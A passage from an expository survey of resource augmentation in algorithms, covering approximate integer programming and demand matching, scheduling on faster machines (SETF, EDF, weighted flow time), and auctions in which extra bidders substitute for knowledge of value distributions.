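The running time is 2^((m/ε)^O(m)) times a polynomial in the input length. The permitted error depends on the largest coefficient, which can be much smaller than the capacity. For a truck that carries 10,000 kilograms in crates weighing up to 500 kilograms each, ε = 0.1 allows an overload of at most 50 kilograms, or 0.5% of capacity.

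The proof again groups similar items, but it keeps their true sizes for longer. Each variable has a column of m coefficients in H. The algorithm divides the space of possible columns into at most (2/δ)^m boxes with sides of length δΔ. It then requires only the total of the variables in each box to be a whole number, so the individual variables can be fractional. For fixed m and δ, the number of totals is constant, and a known algorithm solves such a mixed integer program in polynomial time.

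The algorithm then rounds the fractional variables while keeping the accumulated error small. It fixes the total in each box and moves to a corner of the set of remaining solutions, where the number F of fractional variables cannot exceed the number of independent equations that contain them. Those equations are the m original constraints and one for each box that has fractional variables. Each such box has at least two fractional variables, because its total is a whole number, so F ≤ m + F/2 and therefore F ≤ 2m. Within each box, the algorithm rounds the lowest-cost fractional variables up and the others down, which preserves the total without raising the cost. The error is of order mδΔ, and choosing δ of order ε/m brings it below εΔ.

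For a knapsack with ε = 0.1, ten weight classes are enough. At most two items remain fractional, both in the same class. The algorithm packs the more valuable one and leaves the other out, which changes the load by at most a tenth of the heaviest item's weight.

No exact algorithm can have a running time of this form unless P = NP. Even with one constraint, such an algorithm would solve subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a target. Known exact algorithms for a fixed number of constraints take time that grows with Δ itself, so they are impractical when a coefficient has 30 digits.

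Giving up some value instead of exceeding the capacity also takes more time. For a knapsack with m constraints, such as weight and volume, an approximation scheme that respects every limit takes time of order n to the power m/ε. With two constraints, the exponent of n has to grow as ε shrinks, unless FPT and W[1], two classes in parameterized complexity theory, are equal. With extra capacity, the exponent is the same for every ε. Brinkop and colleagues also cite a sharper lower bound for the problem without extra capacity, but it relies on the exponential-time hypothesis, which is unproven.

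The slack helps little with programs that have many constraints. If all coefficients are 0 or 1, then Δ = 1, and an error below 1 in an equation between whole numbers must be 0. Many NP-hard problems have this form. Brinkop and colleagues can handle many constraints when these form small separate blocks linked by only a few constraints. For such programs with no negative coefficients, their algorithm keeps every constraint within a factor of 1 ± ε. They leave open whether similar results hold for other block structures.

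### Demand matching

Some problems with many constraints, such as demand matching, have enough structure for a different approach. In demand matching, each project has a value and needs the same number of hours from each of two particular people, though this number can vary between projects. The goal is to choose the most valuable set of projects without exceeding anyone's available hours. In graph terms, the people are vertices with capacities and the projects are edges with demands and weights. The problem is the knapsack problem when there are only two people, and it can be solved in polynomial time when all demands are equal.

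In *Bicriteria Approximation Algorithms for Demand Matching*, Pan and Goemans (2026) define an (α, β)-bicriteria approximation as a polynomial-time algorithm whose solution has at least 1/α of the optimal weight for the original capacities and exceeds each vertex's capacity by at most β times the largest demand. The table shows the guarantees for general graphs and the extra hours when the longest project takes 12 hours per person. The first row is an earlier result by Ojas Parekh.

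| β | α | Extra hours per person | Share of the optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 7/6 | up to 12 | 86% |
| 7/6 | 13/12 | up to 14 | 92% |
| 4/3 | 1 | up to 16 | 100% |

In a bipartite graph, where the people form two groups and every project pairs a member of one with a member of the other, β = 1 is enough for α = 1. A greedy rule guarantees (2, 1) on every graph. It goes through the projects in order of value per hour and accepts each one if neither of its two people is over their limit yet, much like the greedy rule for a knapsack of doubled capacity.

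The better guarantees come from rounding a solution instead of the input. The algorithm solves a linear program that allows fractions of projects, accepts projects with value 1, discards those with value 0, and solves the program again for the rest. When a person has at most one undecided project left, the algorithm drops that person's limit, because accepting the project can exceed it by at most one demand. If this process gets stuck, the undecided projects form separate odd cycles in the graph. The algorithm then keeps the better of two solutions. The first adds the best selection from the cycles, with relaxed limits, to the projects already accepted. The second consists of exactly the projects in the cycles. Pan and Goemans show that the optimum is at most the value of the first plus a sixth of the value of the second, which gives the factor 7/6. Bipartite graphs have no odd cycles, so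 the process never gets stuck on them.

Bruce Shepherd and Adrian Vetta proved that, without extra capacity, the problem is NP-hard to approximate within some fixed factor above 1, even when all projects have equal value. It is less clear how much of this difficulty remains with extra capacity. Pan and Goemans prove that no algorithm can improve on the values of α in the table when its result is compared with the optimum of the linear program, but that optimum can be far above anything achievable with whole projects. Suppose three people have 199 hours each, and each pair could share a project that takes 100 hours from both. Nobody has time for two projects, so only one is possible. The linear program accepts 99.5 per cent of all three, for a total of 2.985. Its optimum is nearly three times the true optimum, even though the true optimum is trivial to find. Such examples limit what a proof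 based on this linear program can achieve, but a different method might still reach the true optimum on every graph with β = 1.

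## Scheduling on faster machines, 1995 to 2026

Eisenbrand and Rothvoß used faster processors to save computing time, but scheduling theorists first used extra speed to make up for missing information, as extra cache does in paging. In 1995, Bala Kalyanasundaram and Kirk Pruhs presented the first version of *Speed is as powerful as clairvoyance* (2000), which is about scheduling jobs without knowing their lengths. According to Roughgarden, they were the first to emphasize comparing unequal machines as a general method of analysis. Phillips, Stein and colleagues named the method in *Optimal Time-Critical Scheduling Via Resource Augmentation* (1997) and applied it to scheduling on several machines.

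### Known and unknown job lengths

Jobs arrive over time at a single machine, which can interrupt a job and resume it later without loss. A job is active from its arrival until its completion, and the length of this period is its flow time. The goal is to minimize the total flow time over all jobs. Each active job adds one unit to the total per unit of time, so a schedule has a low total if it has few active jobs at every moment.

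The shortest-remaining-processing-time (SRPT) rule always runs the job closest to completion. Suppose a 60-minute job arrives, followed five minutes later by a 5-minute job. SRPT interrupts the long job, and the flow times are 65 and 5 minutes, for a total of 70. Finishing the long job first would give 60 + 60 = 120. SRPT minimizes the number of active jobs at every moment, so no schedule has a lower total, even one planned with knowledge of future arrivals.

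SRPT needs the length of every job, which an operating system usually doesn't have. A nonclairvoyant scheduler doesn't have a job's length until the job finishes. One nonclairvoyant rule, shortest elapsed time first (SETF), runs the job that has received the least processing so far and divides the machine equally among tied jobs. In the example, SETF also switches to the 5-minute job immediately and reaches the same total of 70.

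It does much worse on other inputs, as does every nonclairvoyant algorithm. Rajeev Motwani, Steven Phillips and Eric Torng proved in 1994 that any deterministic nonclairvoyant algorithm has a competitive ratio of at least order n^(1/3) for n jobs. For randomized algorithms, the ratio is at least of order log n.

### SETF with a tenth more speed

Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs proved that this dependence on n disappears if SETF has a slightly faster machine. For every input and every ε > 0,

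SETF(1 + ε) ≤ (1 + 1/ε) · SRPT(1),

where the numbers in parentheses after the names are machine speeds and both sides are total flow times. The factor is 11 at speed 1.1, 3 at speed 1.5 and 2 at speed 2. (At high speeds the formula is too pessimistic. Later work lowered the factor to 2/s for every speed s ≥ 2, so at double speed SETF already does as well as SRPT.)

An example from Roughgarden shows why the factor must grow as ε shrinks. For ε = 0.1, nine jobs, each of length 1.101, arrive at times 0, 1, 2, …, 8.

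At speed 1, SRPT finishes the jobs in their order of arrival. The first finishes at time 1.101 and the second at time 2.202, and the total flow time is about 13.5. At speed 1.1, SETF has done 1.1 units of work on the first job when the second arrives. Only 0.001 units remain, but the new job has received no processing, so SETF switches to it. The same happens at every later arrival, so at time 9 all nine jobs are still active, each with 0.001 units left. SETF finishes them moments later, with a total flow time of about 45.

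The ratio of the totals is therefore 3.3, well below 11. For small ε, the same construction with about 1/ε jobs gives a ratio near 1/(3ε), so the theorem has the right order of growth. The example depends heavily on the exact speed. At speed 1.11, SETF would finish each job just before the next one arrived, for a total of about 8.9, lower than SRPT's.

### The proof

The proof shows that at any time, SETF has at most 1 + 1/ε times as many active jobs as SRPT. Summing over time gives the theorem. In the example, SETF has nine active jobs at time 9 and SRPT has one, so the ratio is 9, close to the limit of 11.

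A job is lagging if SRPT has finished it by time t and SETF has not. Every job active under SETF is either lagging or also active under SRPT, so it is enough to show that there are at most 1/ε lagging jobs for each job active under SRPT.

Each lagging job j has an interference set, which starts with j alone. The proof repeatedly adds every job that SETF ran alongside or instead of an active job in the set, until none are left to add. The active periods of these jobs cover an interval from some time s to t without a gap. SETF is busy throughout this interval and works only on jobs in the set.

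Let w(i) be the amount of processing that SETF has given job i by time t. Every job i in the interference set of j satisfies w(i) ≤ w(j). If SETF ran i while j was waiting, i had received no more processing than j at that moment. Applying the same argument link by link covers jobs that joined the set through other jobs.

Let L = t − s be the length of the interval. In this time, SETF does (1 + ε)L units of work on the interference set, and SRPT does at most L. They do equal work on the jobs both have finished, and SRPT does more on the lagging jobs because it has finished them and SETF has not. SETF must therefore have done at least εL units of work on jobs in the set that are still active under SRPT.

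Now number the lagging jobs from the latest arrival to the earliest. The interference set of job j contains jobs 1 to j, because SETF starts every new job as soon as it arrives, and each of these jobs arrived while j was active. SRPT completed all of them within the interval, so L is at least w(1) + … + w(j). On the jobs in the set that SRPT has yet to finish, SETF has thus done at least

ε · (w(1) + … + w(j))

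units of work.

We go through the lagging jobs in order and assign ε · w(j) units of this work to each job j. By the last inequality, enough unassigned work remains each time. A job i that is active under SRPT contributes at most w(i) units, and only to lagging jobs j with w(j) ≥ w(i). Assigning x of its units to j therefore uses a fraction x/w(i) of its work, which is at least x/w(j). For each lagging job, these fractions add up to at least ε. For each active job, they add up to at most 1, so there are at most 1/ε times as many lagging jobs as jobs active under SRPT.

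At time 9 in the example, SRPT has finished the first eight jobs, so those eight are lagging and the ninth is the only supplier. SETF has done 1.1 units of work on every job. Each lagging job claims 0.11 units from the ninth job, for a total of 0.88 out of 1.1. The ninth job has room for two more claims, which would bring SETF to the limit of 11 active jobs.

### Slower arrivals instead of a faster machine

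Phillips and colleagues point out that a lower workload has the same effect as a faster machine, which makes the theorem useful to someone who cannot buy one. If the gaps between arrivals grow by a factor s and the machine keeps its original speed, the schedule is the same as on a machine of speed s, except that all flow times are s times as long. For SETF with 10 per cent longer gaps, the bound is therefore 1.1 × 11 = 12.1 times the flow time of SRPT on the same machine with the original arrivals. SETF still has the lighter workload in this comparison, but a system operator can often control how fast a machine accepts jobs.

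### Meeting deadlines

In some systems, every job must meet its deadline. An approximation ratio for lateness or cost is not useful there, and the purpose of extra speed is to make a valid schedule possible. A set of jobs is feasible if a scheduler that knows all of them in advance can meet every deadline at speed 1.

On one machine, the earliest-deadline-first (EDF) rule meets all deadlines whenever any schedule can. Michael Dertouzos and Aloysius Mok proved that no online rule can do this on two or more machines, even if each job's length and deadline are known on arrival.

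The adversary that Phillips and colleagues use is simple with two machines. At time 0, two jobs of length 1 with deadline 2 arrive, together with one job of length 2 with deadline 4. There are two possible continuations:

- Two more jobs of length 1 arrive at time 1, with deadline 2. The four short jobs then need both machines until time 2, and the long job has to wait.
- Two more jobs of length 2 arrive at time 2, with deadline 4. They need both machines until time 4, so the first long job must already be finished by time 2 and has to start at once.

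The scheduler must choose at time 0 whether to start the long job, without information about which of the two continuations will follow. A somewhat faster machine can partly prepare for both. By repeating this dilemma, Phillips and colleagues showed that any online rule needs a speed of at least 6/5. Lam and To raised this bound to about 1.207 in *Trade-offs between Speed and Processor in Hard-deadline Scheduling*.

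Phillips and colleagues also proved that EDF meets all deadlines of every feasible set of jobs on m machines of speed 2 − 1/m. The main step is to prove that, at this speed, any rule that never leaves a machine idle while a job is waiting has at every moment done at least as much total work as any schedule at speed 1.

Suppose this fails for a rule with speed s, and consider the first time t at which the rule falls behind. It must then be behind on some particular job j. Since j arrived, there have been x units of time with all machines busy and y units in which at least j itself was running. The rule did at least s(mx + y) units of work in this period and at least sy on j. The schedule at speed 1 did at most m(x + y) in total and at most x + y on j. The rule was not behind when j arrived, so

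m(x + y) > s(mx + y) and x + y > sy.

Adding m − 1 copies of the second inequality to the first gives (2m − 1)(x + y) > sm(x + y), so s < 2 − 1/m. The rule therefore never falls behind at speed 2 − 1/m.

Under EDF, jobs with later deadlines never delay those with earlier ones, so for any deadline d we can ignore the jobs due after it. A feasible schedule finishes the remaining jobs by time d. EDF has done at least as much work on them by then, so it has finished them too. The same comparison of work done shows that SRPT on m machines of speed 2 − 1/m has a total flow time no higher than the optimum at speed 1. Without extra speed, no online rule has a constant competitive ratio for total flow time on two or more machines.

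EDF needs this much speed. Suppose two machines receive two 30-minute jobs due after 60 minutes and one 60-minute job due one second later. Running the long job on one machine and both short jobs on the other meets every deadline. EDF instead runs the short jobs side by side and starts the long one after 30 minutes, so the long job finishes almost half an hour late. EDF would need machines almost 1.5 times as fast to meet every deadline.

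### Less speed for the same deadlines

Anand, Garg and Megow, in *Meeting deadlines*, reduced the required speed to 1/(1 − (1 − 1/m)^m), which is never more than e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Their algorithm follows an imaginary schedule devised by Lam and To, which may run one job on several machines at once, but only while the job has received less processing than the time since its arrival. This schedule meets every deadline if the jobs are feasible, but no real system can carry it out because a job can occupy only one machine at a time. The algorithm uses the extra speed in place of parallel processing, so that every job has always received at least as much processing as in the imaginary schedule.

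| Machines | EDF | Lam and To | Anand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.58 |

The speeds in the last column are the lowest possible for rules that use only the order of the deadlines. A rule that also uses their actual values might need less speed, since the lower bound for all online rules is only about 1.207. The most widely known rule of this kind, which runs the jobs with the least time to spare, does not improve on the last column. Anand and colleagues show that it needs more speed than their own algorithm on seven or more machines, and a speed of about 1.62 when there are many machines.

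Extra machines help much less than extra speed. A machine of double speed can do the work of two ordinary ones by alternating between their jobs, but two ordinary machines cannot work on one job together. Phillips and colleagues give an example on which EDF fails even with many extra machines. One version of it has 100 jobs of length 2 due at time 200 and one job of length 200 due at time 201. Two machines can meet every deadline if one runs the long job and the other runs all the short ones. EDF fails even with 100 machines, because it first gives every machine a short job and so starts the long one at time 2, too late to finish by 201. With only two machines, EDF would succeed at speed 1.5. The least-time-to-spare rule does better on such inputs, but no constant multiple of the original number of machines is enough for it in general.

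### Jobs of unequal importance

When some jobs matter more than others, the natural objective is weighted flow time, which multiplies each job's flow time by its weight. SRPT is not optimal for this objective, even though the scheduler learns each job's length and weight on arrival. Nikhil Bansal and Ho-Leung Chan proved in 2009 that no deterministic online algorithm has a constant competitive ratio on a single machine, although researchers had long expected some online algorithm to achieve one.

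For randomised algorithms, the best lower bound was 4/3 until November 2026. Lindermayr (2026) then proved in *Weighted Flow Time Does Not Admit Constant-Competitive Randomized Algorithms* that no randomised algorithm has a constant ratio either. Bansal and Chan's adversary chooses the next jobs in response to what the algorithm does. Against a randomised algorithm, the adversary has to fix the input in advance, so Lindermayr's hides the moment at which it compares the two schedules.

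In the smallest case, three jobs of weight 1 arrive, each much shorter than the one before and each too long to finish before the next arrival. A very long job J of weight 2 follows. The adversary then compares the unfinished weight at one of three moments:

| Moment | Probability | Time is enough for | Least possible unfinished weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1/4 | J, or the three other jobs | 2 |
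| Middle | 1/4 | J and the shortest job | 2 |
| Late | 1/2 | J and the two shortest jobs | 1 |

A scheduler that knows the moment leaves an unfinished weight of 1.5 on average. One that doesn't know it can start with J, which leaves 3, 2 or 1 depending on the moment, or with the other three jobs, which leaves J unfinished at all three moments. Starting with J is better, but it still leaves 1.75 on average, and no other order does better. Not knowing the moment therefore raises the average unfinished weight by a factor of 7/6.

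Lindermayr then substitutes the whole construction for the single jobs and repeats this until the factor is as large as desired. Finally, the adversary sends a long stream of short, urgent jobs that keeps the machine fully occupied, so that a gap at one moment dominates the total. The online algorithm can clear its backlog only by delaying these jobs. At speed 1 + ε, it would have enough spare time during the stream to work off the backlog.

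With that much speed, the simple rule of highest density first has a ratio of order 1/ε for every fixed ε > 0. This rule runs the job with the most weight per unit of length.

The lower bound matters little for ordinary workloads. It grows like log log W, where W is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, so forcing even a moderate competitive ratio takes enormous weights and numbers of jobs. The best algorithms without extra speed guarantee a competitive ratio of order log W, and the best achievable ratio could lie anywhere between these bounds.

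### Jobs that cannot be interrupted

Flow time is even harder to minimise if every job must run to completion once it has started. If a thousand very short jobs arrive just after the machine starts a one-hour job, each of them waits almost an hour, while an optimal schedule would have served them first. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Flow Time Minimization*, proved that the best ratio a randomised algorithm can achieve on m machines is of order √(n/m) if it knows the number n of jobs in advance.

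Even when all jobs are known from the start, no polynomial-time algorithm for minimizing total flow time non-preemptively on one machine has an approximation ratio much below √n unless P = NP. *Non-preemptive min-sum scheduling with resource augmentation* (Bansal, Chan and colleagues, 2007) gives polynomial-time algorithms that come within a constant factor of the optimum on a machine that is faster by a constant factor, even for weighted flow time. Here the extra speed compensates for limited computing time, as larger bins do in bin packing.

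### Different machines, and a limit to constant speed

Machines can also be fast at different jobs, as when a graphics processor runs some programs quickly and others slowly. On such unrelated machines, each job runs at its own speed on each machine. Suppose the scheduler knows these speeds and each job's weight but not its length.

One candidate is Proportional Fairness, which divides the processing capacity among the active jobs to maximize the sum of w·log(y), where w is a job's weight and y is the rate at which it progresses. On a single machine, each job gets a share proportional to its weight, so jobs with weights 3 and 1 get three quarters and one quarter of the machine.

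Several researchers believed that on unrelated machines this rule had no constant ratio for weighted flow time at any constant speed. In October 2026, Jäger, Lindermayr and Zondervan refuted this in *Single-Machine Guarantees on Unrelated Machines and Beyond* by proving a ratio of order 1/ε at speed 2 + ε, the same guarantee the rule has on one machine. Their proof covers every system with a form of diminishing returns, where an additional job adds less to the achievable total output when more jobs are already present.

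Edmonds notes in *Every Deterministic Nonclairvoyant Scheduler has a Suboptimal Load Threshold* that sharing processors equally among jobs has a constant ratio at speed 2 + ε but not at speed 2. A better analysis therefore could not reduce the speed this rule needs, whereas SETF needs only speed 1 + ε on one machine. A more complicated algorithm for unrelated machines also works at speed 1 + ε, but its design is specific to that setting.

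Constant extra speed is not always enough. Some jobs need several resources at the same time, such as data transfers that each occupy a series of network links. In the general form of this problem, called polytope scheduling, the rates at which jobs run can be subject to any linear capacity limits. Sungjin Im, Janardhan Kulkarni and Kamesh Munagala proved that a deterministic algorithm that does not know job lengths needs speed that grows at least like √log n, where n is the number of jobs, to achieve a constant ratio for weighted flow time. This growth is slow, since √log₂ n is about 4.5 for a million jobs and 5.5 for a billion. Jäger and colleagues found that speed 4 + ε is enough in the special case where each job occupies two devices at once and each device can handle one job at a time.

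The choice of objective can cause similar problems on a single machine. A job's slowdown is its flow time divided by its length, so delays to short jobs count most. A nonclairvoyant scheduler cannot tell which jobs are short. In *Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling for Minimizing Mean Slowdown*, the guarantee for SETF at speed 1 + ε still grows with the ratio of the longest job length to the shortest.

### Partial knowledge in place of speed

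In *A Little Clairvoyance Is All You Need*, Gupta, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) study how much clairvoyance can replace the extra speed used by Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs. Their scheduler learns a job's length when a fraction ε of the job remains. Without extra speed, their algorithm for total flow time on one machine has a competitive ratio of 1/ε, rounded up to a whole number, and no deterministic algorithm has a lower ratio.

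Until the algorithm learns a job's length, it assumes the job is as short as the evidence allows. Suppose ε = 1/4 and a job has run for 60 minutes without any announcement of its length. These 60 minutes are at most three quarters of the job, so at least 20 minutes remain. The algorithm runs SRPT with these minimum values and replaces them with the true ones as it learns them. Its ratio for ε = 1/4 is 4. Even a short delay in learning the lengths raises the best deterministic ratio, which is 1 if the scheduler learns each length on arrival and 2 if it learns the length after 1 per cent of the job.

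This result also gives a new proof of a guarantee for SETF. Suppose a scheduler at speed 1 receives each job's length when one eleventh of the job remains. A machine of speed 1.1 can copy its schedule without being given the lengths, because it completes each job just as the slower machine reaches that point. Completing the job reveals its length, and the faster machine then idles while the slower one processes the last eleventh. The ratio for ε = 1/11 is 11, the same factor as in the SETF theorem at speed 1.1. Gupta and colleagues show that SETF does as well as this copy.

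Software that estimates running times may struggle to make an exact announcement. In *Better Late Than Never*, Gupta, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) allow the estimate to be both late and wrong. If the estimate arrives while at least a fraction ε of the job remains and has a total error factor of μ, their algorithm achieves a ratio of order μ/ε without knowing ε or μ. This is the best possible order, even for algorithms that make random choices.

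A single signal that the job is "somewhere in the middle" is enough for such an estimate. If the signal comes after 60 minutes, when between a quarter and three quarters of the job is complete, the total length is between 80 and 240 minutes. In general, a signal that comes when a fraction between ε and 1 − ε of the job is complete gives a ratio of order 1/ε².

The algorithm is a variant of multilevel feedback, a method that many operating systems use. Jobs of unknown length start in the first of a series of queues, and each moves to a later queue whenever the processing it has received roughly doubles. The machine gives priority to the earlier queues. Once an estimate arrives, it determines the job's final queue. Another rule prevents the scheduler from starting too many jobs without finishing them.

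Gupta and colleagues describe the older guarantee for faster machines as a comparison of apples to oranges, whereas their own guarantee compares two schedulers on the same machine. Their method requires some information about every job before it finishes, and their guarantees are for unweighted jobs on one machine. When jobs have weights, knowing about the jobs cannot replace a faster machine. Lindermayr's lower bound holds even for an algorithm that knows every job's length and weight in advance, and the time between successive arrivals to within 1 per cent.

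## Auctions with extra bidders, 1996 to 2026

Auctioneers also lack information, because they rarely know how much each bidder would pay. In *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, Bulow and Klemperer (1996) proved that one extra bidder can be worth more to a seller than this knowledge. Later work extended the comparison to sales of several items and to settings where the best auction is also hard to compute.

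### Second prices and reserve prices

In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If a painting is worth £700 to her and the best rival bid is £500, any higher bid wins at £500. If the best rival bid is £800, she could win only at a loss. Bidding her true value is never worse than any other bid, so the painting goes to whoever values it most.

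This outcome may not earn the seller the most money. In the standard model, each bidder's value is an independent draw from a distribution F, where F(p) is the probability of a value below p. With a single bidder, the seller's best strategy is to set a price p, which earns p(1 − F(p)) on average. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best price is 1/2, which earns an average of 1/4.

Roger Myerson found the revenue-optimal auction for any number of bidders in 1981. He gave each value v a virtual value,

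φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where f is the density of F. The expected revenue of a truthful auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner, if a bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing. Bulow and Klemperer interpret φ as the marginal revenue of a monopolist, who has to lower the price for everyone to reach one more buyer. For uniform values φ(v) = 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2, so the seller does better to keep the item than to sell it to a bidder with such a value.

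A distribution is regular if φ never falls as v rises. Uniform and exponential distributions are regular, but a mixture of two very different groups of buyers often isn't. When all bidders share one regular distribution, the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller keeps the item. The best reserve is the price the seller would offer a single bidder. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, compare this auction to an eBay auction with an opening bid.

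### One more bidder

Bulow and Klemperer proved that if bidders' values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve price earns at least as much, on average, as the optimal auction with n bidders, for any n. The seller can run the second-price auction without knowing the distribution.

With two uniform bidders and no reserve, the price is the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3, more than the 1/4 that the best price earns from one bidder. With two bidders and a reserve of 1/2, both values exceed the reserve with probability 1/4, and the price then averages 2/3. Exactly one value exceeds it with probability 1/2, and the price is then 1/2. Expected revenue is therefore 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, less than the 1/2 from three bidders with no reserve.

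| Original bidders n | Second-price, n bidders | Optimal, n bidders | Second-price, n + 1 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.8182 | 0.8183 | 0.8333 |

A seller who has the extra bidder and knows F should still set a reserve. The reserve raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12 with two bidders, but adds almost nothing with ten, because the second-highest bid is then nearly always above the reserve of 1/2.

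The extra bidder doesn't always help. Bulow and Klemperer point out that when the first bidder's value is above 1/2, setting a price of 1/2 earns 1/2, while the auction with a second bidder earns only 11/24 on average. The auction makes up for this when the first bidder's value is below 1/2, because it earns 5/24 on average while the set price earns nothing. Their proof therefore compares marginal revenues instead of prices.

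Kirkegaard, in *A short proof of the Bulow-Klemperer auctions vs. negotiations result*, simplified the argument. The version in Brown University's *The Bulow-Klemperer Theorem* (2025) uses an artificial auction with n + 1 bidders:

1. Run the optimal auction on the first n bidders.
2. If the item remains unsold, give it to the last bidder for free.

This auction earns exactly the optimal revenue from n bidders and always hands over the item. No auction that always hands over the item earns more than the second-price auction. Expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value, so the best such auction picks the bidder with the highest virtual value, even if it is negative. Since all bidders share one regular distribution, that bidder also has the highest value and wins the second-price auction.

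The theorem also gives a guarantee for a seller who cannot recruit extra bidders, which avoids the objection to unlike comparisons raised in paging. Hartline (2026) states in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* that a second-price auction with n bidders earns at least a fraction 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue from the same bidders. To see why, suppose a seller with n − 1 bidders runs the optimal auction for n and simulates the missing bidder. On average, the real bidders pay a fraction 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue from n bidders, so the optimal revenue from n − 1 bidders is at least that high. By the theorem, the second-price auction with n bidders earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n − 1. For two bidders the guarantee is only 1/2, though with uniform values the second-price auction earns 80 per cent of the optimum.

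### Several items

A bidder is additive if her value for a set of items is the sum of her values for the items in it. Even with one additive bidder, selling items separately can earn less than selling them as a bundle. Suppose she values each of two items at 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability. Each item sold separately earns 1 on average whether its price is 1 or 2, for a total of 2. A price of 3 for the pair earns 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 on average, because she refuses only if both values are 1.

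Huang (2026) notes in *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* that even for one additive bidder with independent values, the optimal auction may require infinitely many lotteries, which are options that give the bidder an item only with some probability. Computing the optimal auction exactly is intractable even when each item has just two possible values.

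In *The Competition Complexity of Auctions*, Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2016) ask how many extra bidders would make it unnecessary to compute the optimal auction. The competition complexity of a setting is the smallest number C such that a simple auction with n + C bidders earns at least the optimal revenue from n bidders, for every distribution in the class considered. Their simple auction is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which for additive bidders is a separate second-price auction for each item. Bulow and Klemperer proved that C = 1 for one regular item. Eden and colleagues proved that for m independent regular items, C is at most n + 2m − 2 and at least of order log m.

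The argument for one original bidder starts from a known upper bound on the optimal revenue. This bound counts the full value of every item except the one for which the bidder's value ranks highest within its distribution. For that item, it counts only the virtual value, or zero if this is negative. The bidder's ranks for the m items can then be treated as the ranks of m bidders for a single item j. If the bidder with item j's rank is the highest, she contributes her virtual value. Otherwise another bidder wins and pays at least the value at that rank. Selling each item separately to m bidders with the best reserve price therefore earns at least the upper bound. By Bulow and Klemperer's theorem, adding one more bidder makes up for removing the reserve prices.

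Beyhaghi and Weinberg (2018), in *Optimal (and Benchmark-Optimal) Competition Complexity for Additive Buyers over Independent Items*, observed that such direct matching cannot get much below m bidders. They instead expressed the whole upper bound in virtual values and proved two better bounds, n(ln(1 + m/n) + 2) and 9√(nm). The table gives the number of extra bidders under each bound, rounded up.

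| Bidders n | Items m | n + 2m − 2 | n(ln(1 + m/n) + 2) | 9√(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 5 | 29 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 9 | 285 |
| 100 | 100 | 298 | 270 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 10,002 | 20,002 | 1,273 |

When there are at least as many items as bidders, the logarithmic bound is optimal up to a constant factor. When bidders outnumber items, the best lower bound was of order ln n until *Settling the Competition Complexity of Additive Buyers over Independent Items* (2024) raised it to order √(nm), which matches the upper bound.

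The hard case for the new lower bound uses values that exceed x with probability 1/x, up to a cap of about √(nm). With two items and 10,000 bidders, the cap is about 141. Each second-price auction then sells at the cap unless fewer than two bidders have a value that high, which happens with probability below 1 in 10²⁸. The separate auctions already earn almost everything the items are worth, and the many extra bidders only close a minute gap, so I would not take the lower bound as a reason to recruit hundreds of people. With many items and few bidders, however, the logarithm remains even if the seller accepts a small loss.

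### Outperforming an auction without computing it

In each of these results, the seller earns at least as much with the extra bidders as the optimal auction would have earned from the original ones, without having to compute that auction's menu of prices and lotteries. If the extra bidders do not appear, she still faces the problem of computing the optimal auction.

With a single item, Myerson's auction is already simple to run, according to the 2024 paper on competition complexity, so the extra bidder only removes the need to know the distribution. With several items, extra bidders also remove the need for hard computation, provided that the simple auction is itself easy to run, as it is for additive bidders. If bidders can use only certain combinations of items, determining the winners of a VCG auction can be NP-hard. For such bidders, Eden and colleagues also give a polynomial-time auction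 that needs at most n + 3(m − 1) extra bidders.

### Selling everything as one bundle

A second-price auction that sells all m items as a single bundle can need far fewer extra bidders. For one original bidder, Beyhaghi, Cai and colleagues proved in *Competition Complexity in Multi-Item Auctions* (2025) that m extra bidders are enough for two or three regular items, and asked whether a constant number would be enough for any m. In November 2026, Huang proved that one extra bidder is enough for any m. This doesn't follow from Bulow and Klemperer's theorem, because the sum of regular values need not be regular and the optimal menu may earn more than any price for the bundle.

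Huang's proof compares the value each seller fails to collect. Let S be the bundle's value to one bidder and S′ its value to another. The second-price auction then earns min(S, S′) on average. Under the optimal menu for one bidder, S is the sum of her payment p, her gain u, and the value ℓ of whatever she doesn't receive. Let w = S − u = p + ℓ.

If her value for an item rises slightly, she can keep the same option, and her gain rises in proportion to her probability of receiving the item. So w can rise only to the extent that the menu withholds the item. For independent regular items, Huang deduces that half the average difference between w and the corresponding w′ of a second bidder is at most the average of ℓ. The average of the smaller of two such numbers is their common mean minus half their average difference. Writing E for the average, this gives

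E[p] = E[w] − E[ℓ] ≤ E[min(w, w′)] ≤ E[min(S, S′)].

The last step holds because w never exceeds S.

Bundling loses this advantage once there are two original bidders. Beyhaghi and colleagues show that the number of extra bidders can then grow exponentially with m, even for uniform values. A bundle of 1,000 items with values uniform between 0 and 1 is worth about 500 to almost anyone. If each item goes to whichever of two bidders values it more, their total value is about 667, and with so many items a seller can collect most of that through entry fees. To match that revenue, an auction for the whole bundle would need two bidders with extraordinarily high total values, one to win and the other to push up the price.

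### Many identical units

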